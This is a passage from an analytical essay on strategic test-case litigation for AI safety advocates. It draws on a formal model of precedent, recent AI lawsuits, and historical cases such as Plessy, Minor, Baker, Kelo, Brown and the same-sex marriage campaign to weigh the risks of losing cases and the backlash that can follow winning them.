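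The paper also covers old precedents that the high court no longer agrees with, perhaps because new judges have joined. In the model, the court discards such precedents only when a new ruling leaves no straight boundary that fits all the rulings, and then it discards as few as it can. Dutz and colleagues prove that, although the litigator may not know which ones the court will discard, at most 2d+1 cases are still enough to reach an achievable goal, where d is the number of features. That means five cases for two features and 21 for ten. The rule for discarding precedents is stricter when lower courts copy the nearest precedent on a line. If the high court in the worked example lowered its threshold to 0.55, the ally's loss at 0.58 would stand until someone brought a case with exactly the same facts.

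### How well the assumptions hold for AI

The litigator in the model knows how the high court will rule, but real forecasts are much less reliable. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained an AI model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 82 percent of case outcomes and 74 percent of individual votes, while forecasts from a leading contest for people were right in 76 percent of cases. But Stiglitz's AI model also used the oral arguments, which a group choosing a plaintiff years earlier doesn't have. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose language models on the next term and found that the usual measures overstated how well they did.

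Ordinary lawsuits are harder to predict. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 102,721 American civil cases to forecast whether each would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing settlement. Injury cases were the most predictable, while business disputes and cases with corporate parties were among the least. Forecasts did not improve as more documents came in. The best predictor was how the most similar earlier cases had ended.

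That last finding is bad news for anyone bringing a first case about frontier AI, because few similar cases came before it. The November suit, in which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits use a business-practices statute against large companies, is probably one of the harder cases to forecast. Misjudging the court can also do lasting harm. If the advocates in the worked example believed the threshold was 0.60 and it was actually 0.64, their case at 0.62 would lose, and the boundary could never go below 0.63. A case at 0.70 would have won and moved the boundary to 0.54. Advocates who are unsure of the judges' threshold should therefore start with a stronger case than the model recommends.

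*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models judges, including those on the high court, who can't be sure how they would decide a set of facts until they hear a real case about it. The high court in the model chooses its own cases, and it almost never picks the closest call or the most novel dispute. An advocate who finds an ideal test case at the edge of the law might therefore have trouble getting the court to hear it.

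The assumption that nobody else sues is false for AI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued those companies in September 2026 for allegedly breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development. A win for the subscribers could make it unlawful for companies to coordinate a slowdown on their own, and an AI safety group would not want a court to decide that question first. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June a legal technology company sued the federal government over an export order that had led Anthropic to disable two models. Families and other injured people sue too. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Law360) reports that OpenAI's lawyers asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over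 a mass shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product.

Some of these outside cases have already produced appellate rulings. In August 2026, according to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. The ally's loss at 0.58 closely resembles the case in Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A California appeals court agreed with the trial judge that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health. If the court published that opinion, AI companies can cite it against anyone who makes a similar argument about them.

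*Algorithmic Learning Foundations for Common Law* (Hartline, Linna and colleagues, 2022) also treats the courts as a learning system, but one in which ordinary parties decide whether to sue or settle. It finds that when going to court costs too much for what it offers, people bring too few cases and the law's mistakes persist in the settlements. This is an argument for groups that will pay for a case no single victim would find worthwhile.

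Finally, the model assumes that the high court gives no reasons for its rulings. This is false for nearly all common-law litigation, not just cases about AI, because appellate judges do give reasons and lower courts use them. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) found that in one court the arguments in earlier cases carried about twice as much information about later outcomes as the facts did. In the worked example, the advocates got a boundary of 0.50 from a court that believed it should be 0.60 only because the court didn't explain itself. In a written opinion, the judges could have ruled for the plaintiff at 0.62 and added that anything much weaker would fail.

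A court's reasons can also make a loss more or less damaging. If the ally at 0.58 lost because of a missing document, later plaintiffs could easily distinguish the case. If the judges wrote that AI developers owe no duty to the public, the loss would hurt plaintiffs at every point on the line. Judges can't fully control how others use their opinions. In a copyright case against a legal research startup, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said explicitly that it was not deciding a generative AI case. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in pending AI suits almost immediately.

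## Early cases that lost and the precedents they left

The lawyers in *Plessy v. Ferguson* planned their test case about as carefully as the *Heller* team later planned theirs, but they lost, and the ruling stood for 58 years. During that time, judges also relied on it in disputes that didn't involve railways.

### How a New Orleans committee arranged Plessy

In July 1890, Louisiana ordered railways to carry white and black passengers in "equal but separate" cars. Louis Martinet, a lawyer who edited the New Orleans *Crusader*, called for a test case nine days later. In September 1891, he and seventeen other men from the city's Afro-Creole community formed a Citizens' Committee to bring one. Kinny argues in *Defeat but not Ignominy* (2021) that very few other communities had the education, money and confidence to do it. The committee raised $3,000 from 150 donors, and Albion Tourgée, a white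 novelist and former North Carolina judge, agreed to lead the case without pay.

Tourgée wanted a defendant who looked nearly white, preferably a woman, to show how arbitrary the law's racial line was. Martinet replied that in New Orleans it would be hard to get such a woman refused a seat. They also needed the right criminal charge, because they would have nothing to appeal if the conductor simply put the passenger off the train. So Martinet went to the railways. The companies disliked paying for extra cars, and one told him its conductors didn't enforce the law, but the railways were afraid to oppose it in public.

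On February 24, 1892, Daniel Desdunes, a committee member's son, took a seat in a whites-only car on a train bound for Alabama. A white volunteer complained, Desdunes refused to move, and a policeman and two private detectives took him to a police station, where the committee had an affidavit ready for signing. Louisiana's highest court then held, in an unrelated case, that the state could not apply its segregation law to passengers crossing state lines because only Congress may regulate interstate commerce, and the prosecutors dropped the charge against Desdunes.

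Kinny calls the choice of an interstate train a mistake. The lawyers' letters, quoted in American Heritage's *Plessy v. Ferguson*, suggest that they disagreed about their goal. James Walker, the committee's New Orleans lawyer, liked the interstate commerce argument. Tourgée told him they should seek a decision on whether any state could pass such a law, not an acquittal or "a defect in this law." The committee got the kind of win that Tourgée thought useless and had to start again.

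On June 7, 1892, a shoemaker named Homer Plessy boarded a train that stayed within Louisiana, and a detective hired by the committee arrested him. This time the charge held, but Novick (2016), in *Homer Plessy's Forgotten Plea for Inclusion*, finds a flaw in the preparation. Plessy's lawyers wanted to argue that a conductor who sorted people of mixed ancestry by race would deprive some of them, without a hearing, of a valuable reputation as white. But Plessy had told the conductor that he was "colored," and the detective's affidavit recorded it. Walker kept the remark out of the formal charge, but the Supreme Court still answered that a colored man had no right to a reputation as white.

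The argument was also weak because, as American Heritage points out, it defended a nearly white man against the penalties of being black and did little for black people in general. The committee had chosen Plessy partly for his appearance, which led the lawyers toward a claim that could have helped only a few of the people the law hurt.

### Tourgée's doubts about the Court

Plessy lost in Louisiana's highest court in December 1892, and his lawyers appealed to the US Supreme Court the next month. Since 1877, the Court had lost many of its justices sympathetic to civil rights, according to the Zinn Education Project. In October 1893, Tourgée reviewed the justices' records and, in Kinny's paraphrase, told the committee that the chance of a majority was very slim. He also warned that a defeat would be hard to undo, because the Court prided itself on never having reversed a constitutional ruling.

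Tourgée therefore let the case move slowly. Annenberg Classroom's *Separate But Not Equal* explains that he hoped to use the time to win over public opinion, but it turned further against him. In 1894 Congress repealed many of the civil rights laws it had passed after the Civil War. The next year Frederick Douglass died, and Booker T. Washington gave a famous speech that many understood as accepting segregation. In January 1896, Martinet telegraphed that it would be best to delay the case until the Court's next session, according to New York Heritage's *The Oral Argument*, but the Court heard it that April. By then Tourgée had told a senator that he hoped to give the law "a very black eye" if he couldn't defeat it.

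Dropping the appeal would have confined the bad ruling to one state. The committee continued partly because its members believed that citizens had a duty to resist unjust laws whatever the odds. Martinet had told Tourgée in 1893 that he might not live to see the results. They could not have kept the question from the Supreme Court indefinitely, since nine southern states had passed similar railway laws by 1892 and anyone arrested under one could have appealed. But by continuing, they let the Court rule when their own lawyer expected to lose.

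### What the ruling did to later cases

The Court ruled against Plessy seven to one. Kull (1999) observes in *Post-Plessy, Pre-Brown* that the opinion's implications went well beyond segregated trains, and that it did not suggest separate facilities had to be precisely equal. Justice Henry Brown defended separate cars partly by pointing to segregated schools, which state courts had already approved. In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), the Court reversed the comparison, citing *Plessy* when it let Mississippi exclude a Chinese American girl from a white school. It called the railway question the more difficult of the two.

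*Plessy* also affected what later lawyers had to prove. Justice Brown wrote that segregation marked black people as inferior only because they chose to see it that way. The NAACP's lawyers called psychologists to testify to the opposite. The Court agreed with them in 1954 and added that "any language in *Plessy v. Ferguson* contrary to this finding is rejected" (quoted in Teaching American History's *Plessy v. Ferguson*).

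It is hard to say how much segregation Plessy v. Ferguson caused. Much of the South had passed laws segregating trains before the 1896 ruling, and state courts had generally upheld them. But the Carolinas and Virginia passed theirs only afterward, when opponents could no longer hope for much from the Supreme Court.

The one dissenter, Justice John Marshall Harlan, took up Tourgée's phrase that the law should be "color-blind." Kinny credits the dissent with preserving Tourgée's arguments until *Brown*. That was a small benefit after 58 years, since a dissent isn't binding and the opinion in *Brown* doesn't quote Harlan's.

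### Minor v. Happersett

Virginia Minor, a suffrage leader in St. Louis, tried to register to vote in October 1872, but the registrar, Reese Happersett, refused. A married woman in Missouri could not sue alone, so Minor and her husband Francis, a lawyer, sued Happersett together. The Minors had developed their legal theory three years earlier. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, protects the "privileges or immunities" of citizens. They argued that women were citizens and that voting was one of a citizen's privileges.

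Other women tested the same theory by voting. Susan B. Anthony did so in New York in 1872, and a federal judge ordered the jury to convict her. He fined her $100, and when she refused to pay, he declined to jail her, which closed off her best route to the Supreme Court. The Minors' suit was civil, so it could reach the Court without anyone being jailed.

The law became less favorable to the suffragists while they waited, much as it later did for Plessy. In 1873 the Supreme Court read the privileges or immunities clause very narrowly in the *Slaughter-House Cases*, a dispute among Louisiana butchers. It also let Illinois bar women from practicing law. In 1875 it ruled unanimously in *Minor* that women were citizens but that the Constitution gave no citizen a right to vote. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that if the law was wrong, someone other than the Court would have to change it.

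Suffragists got useful publicity from the case, but the ruling left them no way to win the vote except by persuading men to share it. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the final stage of the campaign, counted 56 state referendums and 480 attempts to get state legislatures to hold them. The Nineteenth Amendment ended the exclusion of women in 1920, 45 years after the ruling.

The rest of the opinion remained precedent after the amendment, however. In *Breedlove v. Suttles* (1937), the Supreme Court cited *Minor* when it allowed Georgia to require people to pay a tax before voting. The man who lost that case was white and had nothing to do with women's suffrage. Southern states used such taxes mainly to keep black people from voting, and the Court did not overrule *Breedlove* until 1966.

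### Baker v. Nelson

Jack Baker, a law student, and Michael McConnell, a librarian, applied for a marriage license in Minneapolis in May 1970. The clerk, Gerald Nelson, refused, and Minnesota's highest court upheld the refusal in 1971. The couple appealed to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed the case in October 1972 without hearing argument. Its one-sentence order gave no reason beyond "want of a substantial federal question."

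The sentence became binding because the case had reached the Supreme Court as a mandatory appeal. The Court can now refuse most cases without affecting the law, but in 1972 federal law required it to decide certain appeals, including those from state rulings that upheld a state law against a constitutional challenge. Dismissing such an appeal counted as a decision on its merits. In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), the Court confirmed that lower courts had to follow these decisions until it indicated otherwise. Congress abolished most mandatory appeals in 1988, but the earlier dismissals remained binding.

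*Baker* bound judges only on the federal Constitution, so couples could still sue under state constitutions, and they won under the Massachusetts constitution in 2003. In federal court, lawyers had to argue that the dismissal was no longer binding. By November 2014, four federal appeals courts had concluded that several later Supreme Court rulings in favor of gay people had undermined *Baker*. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, disagreed that month and said only the Supreme Court could discard the precedent. The Supreme Court took the case to resolve the conflict and overruled *Baker* by name in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015, almost 43 years after the dismissal.

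Few losing cases have had so large an effect with so little reasoning as Baker v. Nelson, a suit over same-sex marriage. If the couple had stopped after losing in Minnesota's Supreme Court, the damage would have been limited to one state. They appealed, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed the case in a single sentence. Probably no one at the time expected that sentence to matter in 2014, when the Sixth Circuit relied on it to uphold four states' bans on same-sex marriage.

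### Scopes and the appeal that never happened

A test case can also fail by producing no ruling its backers can use. In 1925 Tennessee banned public schools from teaching that humans descended from "a lower order of animals." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) advertised for a teacher willing to challenge the ban. Businessmen in the town of Dayton, who wanted the publicity, recruited John Scopes, a science teacher who wasn't sure he had ever taught evolution.

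The ACLU wanted a conviction that it could appeal to the US Supreme Court, so Scopes's lawyer, Clarence Darrow, asked the jury to find his client guilty. The jury did, and the judge fined Scopes $100. But Tennessee's constitution required a jury to set any fine above $50. In 1927 the state's highest court upheld the ban on teaching human evolution but threw out the conviction because the judge had set the fine himself. The court also suggested that the prosecution drop the case. The prosecution did, which left the ACLU with no conviction to appeal.

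Tennessee's ban remained in force until the legislature repealed it in 1967. Mississippi and Arkansas passed similar laws within three years of Scopes's trial, despite ridicule in the national press. The Supreme Court struck down the Arkansas law in 1968, 43 years after the trial, in a test case that a teachers' association had arranged with a biology teacher named Susan Epperson. Desdunes's earlier case had failed for the same reason as Scopes's: a procedural or secondary point favored the defendant and removed the reason for bringing the case.

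### The argument that losing can help

Some scholars think this way of counting misses what advocates gain from a defeat. In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime studied how gay rights groups and the Christian Right used their defeats. A loss can anger a movement's supporters, which brings in members and money. Advocates can also cite it to legislators, voters or state courts as proof that the federal courts won't help. In NeJaime's account, these benefits depend on advocates putting the loss to use.

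NeJaime's main example is *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. At least 21 state gay rights organizations formed between that ruling and 2003, when the Court overruled it in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Eleven states decriminalized sodomy after *Bowers*, eight of them through their courts. Those decisions helped lead to *Lawrence*.

The years after *Bowers* still harmed people. In *Padula v. Webster* (1987), a woman said the FBI had refused to hire her because she was a lesbian. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, reasoning that if a state could criminalize the conduct that defined a group, the group could hardly claim special protection from discrimination. She had no part in bringing *Bowers* and did not benefit from the organizing that followed.

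Depoorter (2013), in *The Upside of Losing*, argues that some cases are worth bringing even when the plaintiff will probably lose. A lawsuit turns an abstract policy into a story about particular people, and the public often sympathizes more with those who lose. The ruling also shows supporters what to change. When judges say they are only applying the law, they direct attention to the legislators who wrote it. Deferential judges therefore help this strategy, and they are also easier to predict.

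Depoorter measures success partly by whether legislators reverse the ruling and partly by whether they become more cautious. His example of caution is *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which opponents of a twenty-year copyright extension lost in the Supreme Court. Press coverage of Disney's lobbying for the extension made the case a symbol, and artists and free speech activists organized around it. When the extension ran out for the first group of works in 2019, Congress did not pass another. The lawsuit may have contributed, though by then technology companies had also become a powerful lobby against longer copyright terms.

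Depoorter acknowledges that the person named in the lawsuit may not share in these benefits. If a group wants a public defeat and its client wants to keep a house, their interests differ. This strengthens Bell's objection that lawyers who serve a cause can neglect their clients.

### What homeowners gained from Kelo

The best evidence for Depoorter's argument is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). The Connecticut city wanted a ninety-acre site for private redevelopment, and about fifteen owners refused to sell. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented them. Governments may take property for "public use" if they pay for it, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the owners, holding that economic development counted as public use. The majority added that states were free to set stricter limits.

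People on the left objected that the ruling favored big corporations, and people on the right objected that it threatened property rights. Within five years, 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such takings, including seven that amended their constitutions. Nine of the twelve states that voted on ballot measures in November 2006 approved them. The Institute for Justice later said that more than 16,000 homes and businesses had been saved since the ruling, but it had an obvious interest in a high number.

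In *The Limits of Backlash* (2009), which Depoorter cites only in a footnote, the law professor Ilya Somin found that the new laws were often ineffective and mostly symbolic. Many banned takings for economic development but still allowed them for "blight," which some states define so broadly that it could describe almost any neighborhood. Measures that citizens put on the ballot tended to be stronger than those that legislators wrote. Somin argues that most voters disliked *Kelo* but didn't know what their own state had done about it, so legislators could satisfy them with weak laws.

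Somin's finding weakens the count of 43 states but doesn't refute Depoorter. Florida, for example, banned takings for blight as well, and owners there are better protected than they were before the case. But the defeat should be compared with a win, which needed only one more vote and would have given owners in every state a constitutional right that no legislature could dilute. Depoorter accepts this, and says the defeat was a success only if the lawyers could not realistically have done better in court, which is at least debatable given the five-to-four result.

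The loss also did immediate harm. A few hours after the ruling, the city of Freeport, Texas, filed papers to seize land from two seafood companies for a private marina. The New London owners lost their land, and the developer never built what the city had planned.

### Why some losses lasted longer

| Case | Lost | Undone | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plessy* | 1896 | 1954 | The Supreme Court, after a planned campaign |
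| *Minor* | 1875 | 1920 | A constitutional amendment |
| *Baker* | 1972 | 2015 | The Supreme Court |
| *Scopes* | 1927 | 1967 | Repeal by the state legislature |
| *Hammer v. Dagenhart* | 1918 | 1941 | The Supreme Court |
| *Bowers* | 1986 | 2003 | The Supreme Court |
| *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* | 2007 | 2009 | An act of Congress |
| *Kelo* | 2005 | Still stands | 43 states changed their own laws |

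In both *Minor* and *Kelo*, the justices told the losing side to seek help from lawmakers. Suffragists waited 45 years for it, while most states gave homeowners at least some help within five. Homeowners were a large share of the electorate and had sympathizers in both parties, whereas women could not vote for the legislators whose help they needed. Black southerners were losing the vote while *Plessy* was pending, so the ruling left segregation to state governments they could not influence. Depoorter's mechanism depends on voters who will punish legislators for doing nothing, and neither the suffragists nor the opponents of segregation had enough such voters.

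Bringing a case that will probably lose is also much less risky when the precedents are already bad. The Supreme Court had approved similar takings in 1954 and 1984, so the Institute for Justice risked little by losing *Kelo*. The Court had never decided the questions in *Plessy*, *Minor* and *Baker*, so those defeats settled them against the challengers.

A loss is easier to reverse when the court was interpreting a statute than when it was interpreting the Constitution. *Ledbetter* was about the deadline in a federal statute for complaining of unequal pay. Lilly Ledbetter lost in May 2007, and Congress rewrote the statute in January 2009. In *Hammer*, the case that the cotton manufacturers arranged against a federal child labor law, the Court held that the Constitution did not let Congress pass such a law. Congress then tried a tax, which the Court also struck down, and proposed a constitutional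 amendment, which too few states ratified. Reformers had broad public support but still waited 23 years for the Court to overrule *Hammer*.

NeJaime and Depoorter both chose examples in which a movement recovered, and neither counts the losses after which supporters gave up. Their work shows that a defeat can be useful, but not how often. It also gives little reason to prefer losing. Gay rights groups made good use of *Bowers*, but they would surely rather have won in 1986.

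The distinction between *Ledbetter* and *Hammer* is probably the most important one for AI safety groups. Suits over technological risk have often failed because a judge found that no existing law covered the harm. If a California court reached that conclusion about frontier AI, the legislature could still pass a law that covered it, and the loss might help persuade legislators to do so. A ruling that the Constitution protects the development or release of AI models would be far worse, because it could also defeat the new law. Companies are likely to make that constitutional argument if they can, so advocates should look for cases that they could lose without the court ruling on it.

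## Court victories and the reactions against them

A movement that wins its test case can still end up worse off. Opponents may organize against the ruling, legislators may override it, and officials may refuse to carry it out. Supporters may also think the fight is over and stop giving time and money. Scholars argue most about two American examples, *Brown v. Board of Education* and the campaign for same-sex marriage. In both, advocates eventually won much of what they wanted, so scholars disagree about how much the courts contributed and what harm the early victories did.

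### Rosenberg's figures on Southern schools

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg (1991), in *The Hollow Hope*, argued that American courts can almost never produce major social reform alone. His best-known evidence is the share of black children in the South who attended school with any white children. The legal historian Michael Klarman (1994), in *How Brown Changed Race Relations*, reproduces the figures:

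| School year | Black children in the South at school with whites |
|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 0.16% |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% |
| 1965–66 | 6.1% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
| 1972–73 | 91.3% |

Nearly a decade after *Brown*, about 99 percent of black children in the South still had no white schoolmates. States on the region's border complied sooner, and by 1963–64, 54 percent of black children in Kentucky attended school with white children. Even the later figures overstate desegregation in the South, because they include black children whose schools had only a few white pupils.

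The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the federal government to cut off money to segregated school districts, and a 1965 law greatly increased the amount at stake. Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2007) tracked the results in *From Brown to Busing*, using records from nearly every Southern district. By complying, the median district could gain federal money equal to about 20 percent of its existing spending. Poorer districts, which had larger grants at risk, were particularly likely to desegregate between 1964 and 1968. Lawsuits reached far fewer districts. Only 7 percent had court-ordered plans by 1964, and just under half had never come under court supervision by 1976, though all of those had desegregated to some extent.

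The figures after 1968 fit Rosenberg's argument less neatly. The largest jump in the table, from 32 to 91 percent, came mostly under President Nixon, who backed away from cutting off funds. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was getting stricter. In 1968 it required a Virginia county to produce a plan that would work immediately, and in 1969 it abandoned the "all deliberate speed" formula it had adopted after *Brown*. Cascio and colleagues don't claim to separate the effects of the money from those of the rulings. But the sequence suggests that judges, who could do little alone, became much more effective once Congress had acted.

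Rosenberg's theory allows for this under conditions that Epstein's (1991) review of *The Hollow Hope* sets out. Reformers need helpful precedents, substantial support in Congress and the executive branch, and either some public support or little public opposition. They also need some way to get the ruling carried out. Government can pay people to comply or penalize them for refusing, private businesses can provide what the court has allowed, or willing officials can cite the order to deflect criticism. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973) established a constitutional right to abortion, doctors and private clinics could offer abortions even where public hospitals would not.

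In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to critics, Rosenberg says his claim covers only nationwide reforms that give basic rights or goods to people who lacked them. He says lawsuits over asbestos, car safety and tobacco had major effects. His argument therefore gives little reason to avoid suing an AI company for an injury, but more reason to doubt that a judge could supervise a whole industry without help from Congress or regulators.

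### Klarman's backlash thesis

Klarman agrees that *Brown* desegregated few schools at first, but he thinks it transformed Southern politics. He argues that race relations in the South were slowly improving before 1954. The number of registered black voters in the former Confederate states rose from 151,000 in 1940 to 900,000 in 1950. Montgomery, Alabama, desegregated its police force in early 1954. That year Jim Folsom, who had appointed fair-minded voting registrars and spoke of brotherhood between the races, easily won Alabama's Democratic primary for governor.

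After *Brown*, politicians competed to defend segregation most firmly. Within two weeks, Birmingham's voters restored a ban on interracial sports that the city council had just repealed. In 1952 Mississippi's voters had rejected a measure to reduce black voting, but after *Brown* they approved it by five to one. By the end of 1955 the Citizens' Councils, which organized white resistance, claimed 60,000 members in Mississippi. Two North Carolina congressmen who declined to sign a manifesto against *Brown* lost their primaries in 1956.

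Klarman gives three reasons why *Brown* provoked more anger than earlier gains had. White Southerners had resented federal interference since the Civil War, the ruling was too clear and too well known to ignore, and it began with grade schools, where white Southerners were most determined to keep segregation. The third reason supports the NAACP's earlier decision to start with graduate schools, but even those cases provoked a political backlash. In 1950 Senator Frank Graham of North Carolina, one of the South's most liberal politicians on race, led his primary by 48.9 percent to 40.5. His opponent, Willis Smith, was about to withdraw when the Supreme Court ruled in two of the graduate school cases, *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*. Smith demanded a runoff, campaigned on the rulings and won.

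Klarman also argues that the backlash eventually helped the civil rights movement. Southern voters had elected men willing to suppress protest by force. In Birmingham in 1963 and Selma in 1965, television audiences saw police attack peaceful demonstrators, and northern whites who had been indifferent began to demand federal laws. President Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights bill eight days after the worst violence in Selma.

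The first half of the thesis is better supported than the second. Much of the shift in Southern politics came before the Montgomery bus boycott became national news in February 1956, so white voters were not simply reacting to protests. The second half depends on a long chain of events, including police chiefs losing their tempers on camera. No lawyer could have planned on those events, and black Southerners lived with the hardened politics in the meantime.

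Klarman and Rosenberg both doubt that *Brown* did much to inspire the civil rights movement. They point out that the *New York Times* reported more civil rights demonstrations per year in 1946–48 than in 1957–59. But Klarman also suggests that fear of being called a communist kept people from protesting in the 1950s. If so, the drop doesn't show that *Brown* failed to inspire people. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in 1958 that the ruling had brought hope to millions. Such statements are some evidence of its influence, though they can't measure it.

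### Marriage from Hawaii to the thirteen amendments

The main gay rights groups did not choose the case that began the national fight over marriage. Three same-sex couples sued Hawaii in 1991 with a private lawyer, after the ACLU and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law group, had declined to join them. In *Baehr v. Lewin* (1993), Hawaii's Supreme Court held that the state needed an unusually strong justification for refusing to let the couples marry, and sent the case back for trial.

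Opponents acted before any couple could marry. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred the federal government from recognizing same-sex marriages and let states refuse to recognize those performed in other states. More than 30 states had their own bans by the end of 1999. Hawaii's voters amended their constitution in 1998 to let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples, which ended the case.

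Vermont's highest court ruled in 1999 that same-sex couples must have the benefits of marriage, and the legislature created civil unions. Sixteen legislators who had voted for civil unions lost their seats in 2000. In *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), the highest court in Massachusetts became the first in the country to legalize same-sex marriage. In 2004, voters in thirteen other states amended their constitutions to ban it, eleven of them on the day George W. Bush won reelection.

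The historian John D'Emilio, a supporter of gay rights, called the marriage campaign "an unmitigated disaster" in 2006 because it had produced so much new law against gay people. The political scientist Thomas Keck (2009), in *Beyond Backlash*, accepts the defeats but thinks such accounts leave out the gains. Before *Baehr*, no state legislature had passed even a modest partnership law. In 1997, Hawaii's legislature gave same-sex couples limited rights, though more than any other state then offered. Between 1997 and 2008, legislators in twelve states expanded couples' rights. Keck argues that the demand for marriage made lesser reforms look like moderate compromises.

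The rulings also changed which side had to win a vote. Before *Goodridge*, opponents of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts only had to block bills. Afterward, they had to pass a constitutional amendment. More than 6,000 couples had married within eight months, which gave legislators a reason to refuse. Supporters of the ruling survived all seven primary challenges in 2004 and gained seats in that election and the next. By June 2007, opponents could not get the votes of the quarter of legislators they needed to advance their amendment.

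The effect on the 2004 presidential election is less certain. Rosenberg and Klarman think the reaction to *Goodridge* helped Bush, and Keck thinks they make a strong case for Ohio and Iowa. But he says they relied too much on what opponents of same-sex marriage claimed after the election and did not address political scientists who disagreed. In 2006, New Jersey's highest court ruled for same-sex couples two weeks before the midterm elections, with no visible effect on the results.

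The harm done by the state bans is also hard to assess. No state had allowed same-sex marriage in 1993, so most of the bans made a future right harder to win without taking away anything couples already had. Some bans did take away existing benefits. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2008 that the state's 2004 amendment barred public employers from giving health benefits to their workers' same-sex partners. Those families were left worse off, and an ordinary bill could not restore their benefits.

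### "Make Change, Not Lawsuits"

California's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in May 2008. Unlike Massachusetts, California would marry couples from anywhere, and gay rights lawyers expected some of them to go home and sue. In June, nine groups, including the ACLU and Lambda Legal, published a memo asking couples not to sue. Lambda's legal director called the joint statement unprecedented, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gay pairs are urged not to sue*.

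The groups feared losing in court more than they feared a backlash against winning. The revised version, the ACLU's *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* (2009), explains how a loss could do harm even though the couples already could not marry. If a state's judges rejected a claim too early, a later win would require them to overrule themselves, which usually takes years. Judges elsewhere might copy their reasoning, as courts in New York, Washington and Maryland had done after what the groups called unnecessary losses in Arizona and Indiana. A ruling that the constitution did not protect gay couples could also hurt gay people in disputes over jobs, adoption and child custody.

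A loss in the US Supreme Court would be the most damaging. The groups noted that the Court had taken 17 years to reverse *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which they considered fast, and that it seldom moves far ahead of public opinion or the law in most states. They therefore wanted to win in the friendliest states before challenging the Defense of Marriage Act. Where possible, they wanted to win those states through legislators, to show popular support. An allied group had already filed a narrow suit in Massachusetts that sought only federal recognition of marriages the state had approved.

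The memo also advised couples in states with bans not to sue private employers. Juries might see the employer as an innocent bystander, and the suit could anger people whose support the movement would need. The groups suggested asking employers for benefits and talking with friends and relatives about marriage.

In November 2008, 52 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 8, which ended same-sex marriage there. Groups that supported same-sex marriage wanted to reverse it in another vote. They warned in a joint statement published by the ACLU that losing a federal case would probably set back the campaign nationwide. Mathew Staver, an opponent, had predicted that somebody outside the usual groups would sue anyway. In May 2009 two prominent lawyers, Theodore Olson and David Boies, sued on behalf of two couples.

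Their case, *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, ended better than the groups had feared. The couples won at trial, and in June 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal because Proposition 8's sponsors lacked standing. Same-sex marriages resumed in California, but the case set no national precedent. The same day, in *United States v. Windsor*, the Court struck down the part of the Defense of Marriage Act that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. *Windsor* was the narrower case, and it depended on states having legalized same-sex marriage first, much as the groups had planned.

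Federal judges then relied on *Windsor* to strike down one state ban after another. Same-sex couples could already marry in most states when the Supreme Court ruled for them nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). Gallup found 60 percent support for same-sex marriage that May, up from 27 percent in 1996. The law professor Reva Siegel argues in *Community in Conflict* that the fight over the courts helped change public opinion. That is plausible, but support also rose as more people came to know openly gay friends and relatives, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

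Officials complied with *Obergefell* much faster than with *Brown*. A county clerk in Kentucky went to jail for five days after refusing to issue marriage licenses, but few others held out for long. Most of the public agreed with the ruling, and a clerk could comply by processing a form, whereas desegregating a school district meant reassigning thousands of children despite local opposition.

### Abortion politics before Roe

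Many people blame *Roe* for the bitterness of American abortion politics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, thought the Court had acted too soon and cut off a movement that was changing state laws. Rosenberg thinks abortion might have become just as available without *Roe*, since eighteen states had already loosened their laws and doctors performed nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972. He also says the victory demobilized supporters of abortion rights, while it appears to have roused their opponents.

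Linda Greenhouse, a journalist who covered the Supreme Court, and Siegel challenged this history in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (2011). They found that the conflict was escalating before the ruling. The Catholic Church had organized against reform since the 1960s, and legislative progress had largely stalled after 1970. New York legalized most abortions that year, but in 1972 its legislature voted to repeal the law, and only the governor's veto saved it. Nixon's strategists were already using abortion to attract Catholic voters who usually voted Democratic.

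Greenhouse and Siegel also show that the parties did not divide over abortion as soon as the Court ruled. In a 1972 Gallup poll, 68 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats agreed that the decision should be left to a woman and her doctor. Republicans in Congress became the more reliable opponents of abortion only at the end of the decade. Their evidence shows that legislative reform had provoked an organized reaction before *Roe*, though it doesn't prove that *Roe* had no effect. In *Backlash to the Future?* they apply the same history to marriage and question whether court rulings provoke a worse reaction than legislation would.

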